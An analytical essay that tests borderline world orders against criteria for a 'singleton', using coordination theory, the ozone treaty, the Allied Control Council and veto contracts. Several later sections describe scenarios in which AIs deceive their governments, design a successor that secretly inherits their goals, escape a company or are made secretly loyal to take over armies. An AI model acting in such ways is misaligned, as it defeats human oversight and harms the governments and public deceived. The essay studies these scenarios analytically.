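Some coordination problems arise even though people partly agree about what is good. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, studies goods that many people value for moral reasons but nobody values enough to provide alone. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, so without an agreement they all choose the simulations. If they all chose the civilisations, there would be a million galaxies that each owner values a thousandth as much, so the outcome would be a thousand times better by each owner's own standards.

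Forethought also works out how people would spend $100 trillion if they valued a dollar's worth of their own simulations five billion times as much as a dollar's worth of the shared good. The people in this example want basic goods such as food too, but they value each extra unit less the more they have.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
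| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With coordination, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, which that person values twice as much as a dollar of simulations. A dictator has nobody to make this bargain with, so a world dictatorship could have every ability the coordination test requires and still spend nothing on the shared good that all its subjects value.

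Voluntary contracts may not solve these problems. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, but if it requires only 90% to sign, each person hopes that enough others will sign without them. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people value the shared good 1% as much as their own simulations, a 90% contract has only about a one-in-three chance of success. With a hundred million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much, the chance is about one in a hundred thousand, even though success would give each person a benefit worth $900 for a payment of $1.

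People might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that whoever designed the contract would leave them out and they could avoid paying. Forethought concludes that taxation is the best solution it knows of, though it would accept a few governments instead of one.

These results depend heavily on what people want. They assume that people value twice as many simulations exactly twice as much. If people instead give a fixed share of their income to moral causes however much good it does, as many seem to do now, coordination would not increase their giving. And if people soon have all they want for themselves, a dictator may give more than a coordinated population. The calculations still show that people can agree on what would be good without being willing to pay for it.

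### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that independent states can sometimes solve global coordination problems. Each country got the full benefit of using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in its refrigerators and spray cans, but the damage to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, affected everyone.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The treaty has eliminated many ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*. In *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Wang (2026) reports that the ozone layer has been recovering since 2000 and that the 2025 hole over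 Antarctica was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992.

The 2026 ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). But NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the extra loss to weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track. If present policies continue, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to a 2022 assessment summarised in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that space debris and emissions from chemicals used in manufacturing could delay this by up to a decade. Countries have therefore solved the problem in the sense that they have stopped most of the damage, though the repair will take decades.

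No world government made them do this. Members may not trade the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, which gave outsiders a reason to join. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that the Multilateral Fund helps developing countries meet their obligations. Members can tighten the timetable for substances already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the result binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The treaty's governing body thus has a little discretion of its own, but only over ozone and closely related matters.

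Solving one global coordination problem is not enough to pass a test that requires solving all of them. But we can imagine a world with a separate treaty for every major problem, each working as well as this one.

### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often manage shared resources without a state or private owners in charge. Assadi retells her example of Alanya, a Turkish fishing community. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers could easily monitor the system themselves, because anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person entitled to it.

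Ostrom called systems with many independent decision-making centres "polycentric". Her cases include common land in Switzerland and Japan that villagers have managed for centuries, and a fishery at Alanya, Turkey. But Alanya had only about a hundred fishers, who could see one another at work and who lodged their yearly agreement with the mayor and the local police. Great powers can hide what they do, and they have no police force to turn to. Ostrom's work shows that coordination doesn't always need a central ruler, but it leaves open whether the villagers' methods would work for secret weapons.

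Separate solutions can also interfere with one another. Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. To correct this side effect, the treaty's members had to negotiate a new amendment. In 2016, almost three decades after the original treaty, they agreed to cut HFCs as well. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), this change should prevent between 0.3 and 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

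Whether a world of treaties would be a singleton depends on how it deals with new coordination problems. If governments have to start again each time, and any great power can refuse to take part, the world is multipolar, and the problems it solves are ones that didn't need a singleton. If governments have a standing procedure that reliably produces a new treaty, fixes conflicts with old ones and gets everyone to comply, the world has a single agency made up of many centres. That world would be a singleton, though it might look very much like a set of independent states, so its successes wouldn't show that a singleton is unnecessary.

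### An incompetent dictatorship

Suppose a dictator commands every army on Earth, collects taxes everywhere and has no rivals. She orders a limit on fishing. Officials in every district know the boats are catching too much, but each is afraid to be the only one to report it, so they all falsify their figures and the fish disappear. Every official would have preferred that they all report honestly. The dictator can't solve the problem because she never finds out about it.

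Something like this happened in China in the late 1950s, even though the country had a single government. Local officials competed to report impossible harvests, the state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

A defender of the test could say that the dictatorship isn't a singleton until it becomes more competent. But it has no independent rivals, so it isn't multipolar either, and we would need a third category for a world ruled by one person whose orders sometimes work badly. A defender could instead say that the dictator has the ability to solve global coordination problems because she could hire better officials. But by that standard, almost any ruler has the ability, however incompetent.

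Bostrom can't easily exclude her, because he says in his 2005 note that some singletons would be rigid, unimaginative and inefficient, and that the cost of their bureaucracy might exceed the gains from coordination. He also points out that a bad singleton, unlike a badly run state, has no competitors that it might lose out to or learn from.

A weaker and more plausible condition is that any singleton can settle conflicts in which the only obstacle is that nobody can decide for all the parties. The dictator has ended arms races between states, for example, because no independent states remain to compete. To save the fish, she would also need accurate reports from officials who are afraid to tell her the truth.

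## Borderline world orders sorted by test

The incompetent dictator passes the no-rivals test but may fail the coordination test, so the tests can give different results for the same world. We need to settle on one version of each test to compare harder cases.

Only powerful actors count in the shared-goals test, meaning those that could defy or block the others and get away with it. A body can pass the enforcement test even if it has very few rules. The no-rivals test requires the ability to prevent rivals from emerging. The coordination test requires that some agency would solve coordination problems, both new and old, if it tried. Final authority belongs to the body that officials and armed forces would follow in a conflict, whatever the law says.

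### Two powers that can veto each other

Suppose two powers, A and B, have disarmed every other country and police the world through a council that acts only when both agree. Nobody polices A and B themselves, but to a small country the council looks like a world government, because it sends inspectors, and troops if the country cheats.

The two powers presumably have different goals, or they would have little use for vetoes, so this world fails the shared-goals test. They might still seem to form a single agent, since the council never does anything that either opposes. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online post about agents made up of smaller agents, illustrates the difficulty. John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. The numbers show how much each likes three toppings.

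| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from pepperoni to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore keep whichever of the two arrives first, and we can't say which one the pair prefers. They can also get stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni, if the only way to get from mushroom to pepperoni is through anchovy, because John will veto the swap to anchovy.

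The post's solution is a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. This gives the pair a complete ranking of the three toppings. If one kind of swap comes up much more often than the other, they can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up, so that both still expect to gain. A and B could trade vetoes in the same way and become more like one agent with each trade, but each can take its vetoes back as long as it has an army.

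The Allies ran a similar system in Germany after the Second World War, with four powers instead of two. Under the *Statement on Control Machinery in Germany* (1945), the British, American, Soviet and French commanders each had supreme authority in their own zones and decided matters affecting the whole country jointly and unanimously. When their Control Council first met, on 5 June 1945, the Soviet commander, Georgy Zhukov, said that the council could not function until the armies had withdrawn into their zones. According to the US State Department briefing paper *Policy Toward Germany*, the meeting achieved nothing beyond issuing a declaration.

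The council later passed laws for the whole country, including one that dissolved the Nazi Party. But when it wanted freer trade between the zones, it could only ask their commanders to allow it. The Soviet delegation walked out in March 1948, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states.

Under a directive from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the council's authority was "paramount throughout Germany", and their commander had to carry out any policy it agreed on. Where it had agreed on nothing, he had to follow the orders of the Joint Chiefs. A veto therefore left no common policy in force, and each of the four governments, all with armies in Germany, could set its own.

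If two powers instead merged their forces under officers who obeyed only the council, a veto would leave the last joint decision in force everywhere, as a blocked proposal does in Yudkowsky's galactic operating system. The council would then pass the enforcement and no-rivals tests and have final authority. To pass the coordination test too, it would need a way to break ties, such as a casting vote that alternates between the powers. But if each army takes orders from its own capital after a veto, as in Germany, the world fails every test and is multipolar, even if the two powers agree about almost everything.

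### A jointly built successor

Suppose that A and B hand over their armies, money and information to a machine they have designed together. If an outcome is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, the machine gives it a score of *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*, where *w* is the weight of A's goals. It then chooses the option with the highest score. The table shows its scores for three options.

| Option | Worth to A | Worth to B | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
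|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Third | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The machine chooses the third option whenever A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, which includes equal weights. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, it chooses the first option, and B gets nothing.

The weights mean little until the powers agree on how to measure their goals. B has an obvious reason to exaggerate. If it tripled all its numbers, the second option would be worth 30 to B and the third 21. With equal weights, the second option would then score 15 and the third 14, so the machine would choose B's favourite.

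B might accept a weight of 0.2 if it expected to do better in later decisions, or if a war would leave it with even less. Lopsided weights affect whose goals the machine pursues, but it is still the single agency at the top, just as it would be with equal weights.

The well-known justification for the formula is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains. If an agent acts for several parties with the same beliefs, and no alternative to its policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, then its policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of what the parties want.

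### What changes at the handover

Two armed powers could also choose the third option by treaty, and each would get 7. But each would still rather have 10, so each would have to watch the other and keep enough weapons to punish cheating. The treaty can then deter A from taking the first option, its favourite. After the handover to a machine that weights A and B equally, nobody with any power wants to take that option, because the machine scores it 5 and the third option 7.

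New questions also become easier to settle. The machine carries out whichever response has the highest score, so the two powers don't have to negotiate over each question as the parties to a treaty must. Neither power can block the machine or leave the arrangement, because neither has an army any more.

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies, which can either trade with one another or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides what it knows. Merging avoids these problems, but the merged company has to manage people whose interests differ from its own. Two AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to check its design only once, during construction, which Dai thought would be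 much easier than verifying what program an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers what such a merger would mean for everyone else. Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would respect people's property if they used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. But merged AIs wouldn't need those laws, so people couldn't count on the laws to protect them.

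*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a merger of this kind. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese AI persuade their countries to build up enormous arsenals, then propose that a new AI, Consensus-1, replace them both. The governments believe Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the AIs that designed it, and it "has no rival". The fraud doesn't change the number of agencies, since an honest Consensus-1 would have been just as much in charge.

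The replacement can't happen all at once. In a case from the scenario's appendix, one side breaks the agreement when 30% of its computers are already running the new AI. The side that broke it would have to fight those computers as well as the whole of the other side. If each side started with one unit of computing power, it would have 0.7 units against 1.3. If it waited until 90% of its computers had changed over, it would have 0.1 against 1.9. The two agencies therefore become one gradually, and the handover becomes practically irreversible well before it is complete.

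### Could they trust the successor?

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could merge this way. If the American AI were much more capable, the Chinese one would have no good way to tell whether the design was honest. An AI's goals might also be too entangled with the rest of it to extract and combine with another AI's in a reasonable time. Dai's single check could therefore be hard to carry out.

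Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler alternative. Suppose a war has a 40% chance of leaving the American AI in control, a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese one in control, and a 50% chance of destroying both. They could instead agree to a draw with an 80% chance of deleting the Chinese AI and a 20% chance of deleting the American one. This would double each one's chance of ending up in control. But, as Gatlen recognises, the loser would still have its weapons and would rather fight than accept deletion. The lottery works only if a third party can enforce the result, and none exists while the two AIs are the strongest powers.

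Dai's 2008 message raises a similar problem about minds that can't build a successor but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt one combined goal if a trusted outsider checked that everyone had done so. As more of them merged, fewer outsiders would remain. The last two groups would have none to check their merger, so the world might be stuck with two powers.

Somebody outside the agreement could also keep the power to shut down the successor. Dai argues that if an AI's owners can shut down both it and any successor it builds, it probably can't merge with an AI that nobody can shut down. If the merger went ahead, the owners would be rivals to the successor, because they could stop it without taking part in its decisions.

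### When a fixed sum is not enough

Two powers that trusted each other perfectly might still reject a successor that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their goals, because it might pursue only one side's goal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that wants at least 60% of the accessible universe made into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% made into staples. Neither gets any value from a smaller share. A successor that gave their goals equal weight would pursue whichever had the slightly better chance of success, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but the successor would have no reason to toss the coin, because an even chance of each goal can't score higher than the better goal alone. If the AIs tossed it before building the successor, the loser could still back out.

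Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs 2 units, and the contents are worth 3. The AIs favor different combinations, and each is 90% sure of its own. Acting alone, each would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its guess and would go ahead. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units, and leave the safe alone. Knowing this, the AIs would refuse to merge.

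Disagreement can also make a better bargain possible. In Critch and Russell's example, two people about to share a cake disagree about what colour it will be, and both expect to gain from a policy that gives the whole cake to whoever guesses right.

The same bargain would work for A and B. Suppose A is 90% sure next year will be wet, and B is 90% sure it will be dry. They could tell the successor to choose the first option after a wet year and the second after a dry one. Each would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 7 from the third option.

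No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict the successor's observations. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and the year is wet. The successor multiplies each power's weight by the probability that power gave to a wet year, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 for B. A's share of the total is now 0.9, so the first option scores 9 and beats the third.

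B would then get nothing and would have good reason to back out. It could do so if the bet were part of a treaty, but not after the handover. The successor can therefore honour bets that two armed powers would be foolish to make with each other. The successor also passes every test, including the shared-goals test, which it passes trivially because no other actor could defy it.

### A parliament with all the force and no majority

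In one borderline case, a world parliament commands the only army on Earth and everyone obeys its existing laws, but its factions are too divided to pass new ones. This differs from a world order where two powers hold vetoes, because the soldiers have only one body to obey. If the parliament agreed on something, nobody could resist it.

From the middle of the seventeenth century to the late eighteenth, any deputy in Poland-Lithuania's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed by shouting an objection. If each of 200 deputies independently has a 1% chance of doing this, a session has only about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of surviving. Poland-Lithuania's neighbours exploited its weakness and eventually divided the country among themselves. A world parliament would have no neighbours, so it could stay deadlocked for much longer.

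Voting down a proposal can be a decision to keep the old rules, but sometimes the old rules stay even though no member wants them. Suppose a third of the members want to close the laboratories that could make a deadly virus, a third want to license them, and a third want to spend the money on vaccines. Every member prefers any of these plans to doing nothing, but no plan has a majority, so nothing happens. The members have a coordination problem among themselves, even though an army is ready to carry out whatever they decide.

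A small change in procedure would break the deadlock. If one plan dropped out and the members voted again, one of the other two would win. So we need to know whether the parliament can change its procedure in time, or its constitution provides a fallback such as an emergency committee. Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a new government in 2010 and 2011. A caretaker government ran the country in the meantime, and sent aircraft to the war in Libya with parliament's support.

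With a fallback like this, the world parliament would be a slow and clumsy singleton. Without one, it would pass the enforcement and no-rivals tests and have final authority, but fail the coordination test. The world wouldn't be multipolar either, at least at first. If the deadlock lasted for decades, the generals carrying out the old laws would have to make more and more decisions themselves, and the soldiers might eventually stop looking to parliament for orders.

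### A machine that can't revise its rules

An unstoppable machine that enforces a fixed list of rules passes the enforcement test. It also passes the no-rivals test, because nobody can threaten it. But somebody else has to decide whatever the rules don't cover.

A world under the machine could be multipolar or a singleton, depending on how its people are governed. If they have two hundred independent governments, the world is multipolar on everything the machine's rules leave open. If people everywhere elected a single government, it could decide anything the machine didn't forbid. That government would be supreme in Hart's sense, since he argued that a supreme lawmaker can have limits, and it would have to work around the machine much as it does gravity.

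*AI 2027* mentions a machine of this kind, a successor "bound to always obey the agreed-upon treaty", as an alternative to one that pursues a compromise between two sets of goals. Both designs would stop either side from cheating, but only the successor with compromise goals would have goals to follow in situations the treaty didn't cover.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, is harder to classify. Three AIs design a new version of Consensus-1 to enforce an arms control treaty and a secret agreement about who gets the rest of the universe. A Chinese AI gets 50% of space, an AI that escaped from an American company gets 25%, and an AI working for the United States and its allies gets 25%. The three AIs survive, and each pursues its own goals in its own share, with Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter.

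If Consensus-1 can only enforce the agreed shares, three agencies will have to negotiate whenever a new danger crosses the borders between them. If it can also decide how to respond to such dangers, and the three have to comply, there is one agency at the top, and the three are in roughly the same position as provinces in a federation.

Fixed rules can also leave a machine some discretion, because it has to interpret them. If a rule bans weapons that could kill a million people, and a laboratory creates a dangerous virus to test vaccines, the machine has to decide whether the virus is a weapon. A rule against "serious threats to humanity" would leave it even more to decide. If the rules were vague enough, the machine might have nearly as much discretion as a government, even if it could never change them.

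### A secret controller and an emperor nobody obeys

In one hypothetical world order, a single controller secretly directs the leaders of two hundred countries. The countries are legally separate states with their own flags, elections and armies, and they seem to quarrel in the usual way, but the controller decides whether they go to war.

A world with an emperor whom nobody obeys fails every test unless somebody else is actually in charge. Every constitution might say that the emperor's decrees are final, but no official carries them out. Joshua Norton of San Francisco, who had even less legal standing, proclaimed himself emperor of the United States in 1859 and ordered Congress to dissolve, but Congress continued to meet.

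The secret controller has a much better claim to be the top agency. People can live in a singleton without knowing it, as with Bostrom's discreet machine. Real states have also had rulers behind the scenes. In Manchukuo, which Japan set up in north-east China in 1932, Chinese ministers headed the government departments, but Japanese officials and army officers made the important decisions.

Secrecy restricts what the controller can do. A president who gave away a province for no apparent reason might lose power in a coup, so every order needs a plausible excuse. The need for an excuse would rarely prevent the controller from solving a coordination problem. To end overfishing, the controller could have the leaders hold a summit, argue for a few days, and announce quotas the controller had already chosen.

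It matters more whether the controller's power depends on secrecy. Suppose the controller blackmails every president, and each believes they are the only victim. If a newspaper exposed the scheme, the presidents could defy the controller together, and their soldiers would probably follow them.

A controller with loyal armed forces would be in a stronger position. In another appendix, *AI 2027* describes how a few people could make AIs secretly loyal to them and have those AIs build successors with the same loyalty. If the AIs came to run the armies, these people could keep up the appearance of democracy by faking elections, or by manipulating public opinion so well that they didn't need to fake them. Exposure would embarrass them, but the drones would still obey them. Such a controller would pass every test, although no law gives it any authority.

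### A market with no aims

A global market with nobody directing it would have no aims for the world as a whole, even if it shaped every outcome. Its prices could determine which cities grew, which diseases got a cure and which governments could afford an army.

*Why Not Subagents?* partly challenges this view. One of its writers had earlier argued that markets don't maximise anything in particular, because which trades they accept depends on the trades they have already made. The post argues that traders would gain from contracts that removed gaps in the market's preferences. With enough contracts, the whole market would behave like a single agent with one set of preferences. It might then count as a coherent agent in the EA Forum wiki's sense.

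The paper acknowledges that most economists don't think real markets behave like this, and that the argument becomes more complicated if traders have different beliefs. Someone would also have to enforce all these contracts. If traders could break them whenever they benefited, the gaps would return. If a court could enforce them everywhere, that court, or whoever commanded its police, would be a better candidate for the top agency than the market.

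### The cases compared

The table includes these cases and five from earlier sections. The restrained hegemon is the one that destroys any factory that could make weapons to match its own and ignores everything else.

| World order | Shared goals | Enforcement | No rivals | Coordination | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers with vetoes | Fails | Depends on whom the armies obey after a veto | Depends on whom the armies obey after a veto | Depends on whether the powers can break ties and make the result stick | Depends on whom the armies obey after a veto |
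| Jointly built successor | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Deadlocked parliament | Fails | Passes | Passes | Depends on whether it has a way to break the deadlock | Passes |
| Machine with fixed rules | Fails | Passes | Passes | Depends on who decides what the rules leave open | Depends on who decides what the rules leave open |
| Secret controller | Depends on whether control would survive exposure | Passes | Depends on whether control would survive exposure | Passes | Depends on whether control would survive exposure |
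| Emperor nobody obeys | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Restrained hegemon | Fails | Passes | Passes | Depends on whether it could govern if it tried | Depends on whether it could govern if it tried |
| Identical agents out of contact | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Moral code without amendment | Fails | Passes | Depends on whether the code forbids takeovers | Fails | Fails |
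| Federation with a right of exit | Fails | Depends on what members may do after leaving | Depends on what members may do after leaving | Depends on what members may do after leaving | Depends on what members may do after leaving |
| Strongest surviving village | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether it could stop a distant rival | Fails | Fails |
| Global market | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

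Two of the passes are weak. The hegemon passes the enforcement test only because it has a single rule, and the identical agents pass the no-rivals test only because each is alone in its region.

### Where the tests disagree

The shared-goals and enforcement tests give different results more often than any other pair, in five of the nine rows where both have a definite result. The parliament, the fixed-rule machine, the hegemon and the moral code can all enforce rules on actors with different goals. The identical agents share every goal but can't enforce anything on one another.

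Six of the world orders pass the enforcement test, but only the successor and the secret controller clearly pass the coordination test too. The code fails the second test. The parliament, the machine and the hegemon might also fail it, because each can enforce existing rules but may be unable to make a new decision or get the world to act on it.

The coordination and final authority tests agree in every row where both have a definite result, but they could differ in other cases. A permanently deadlocked parliament would have final authority without solving any problems. A blackmailer could solve many problems but would lack final authority if a newspaper article could end their power.

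Some of the uncertain cells don't matter much. Neither the village's world nor the code's would have a body that could make decisions for everyone, even if the village could stop every distant rival or the code forbade every takeover. In the other doubtful cases, one or two facts would settle most of the question. For the parliament, we would check whether its rules of procedure included a way out of deadlock. For the fixed-rule machine, we could count the governments living under it and check whether they had a common way to decide new questions. To find out whether the hegemon could govern, we would look for inspectors, courts and tax collectors as well as bombers.

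The remaining facts concern how people with weapons would behave in a crisis that may never have happened. For two powers with vetoes, the best evidence would be their armies' standing orders, like those the American commander had in 1945. For the federation, we would need to know what the other members would do if one left and began to rearm. For the secret controller, we would need to know whom the soldiers would obey after the secret became public, which even the controller might not know.
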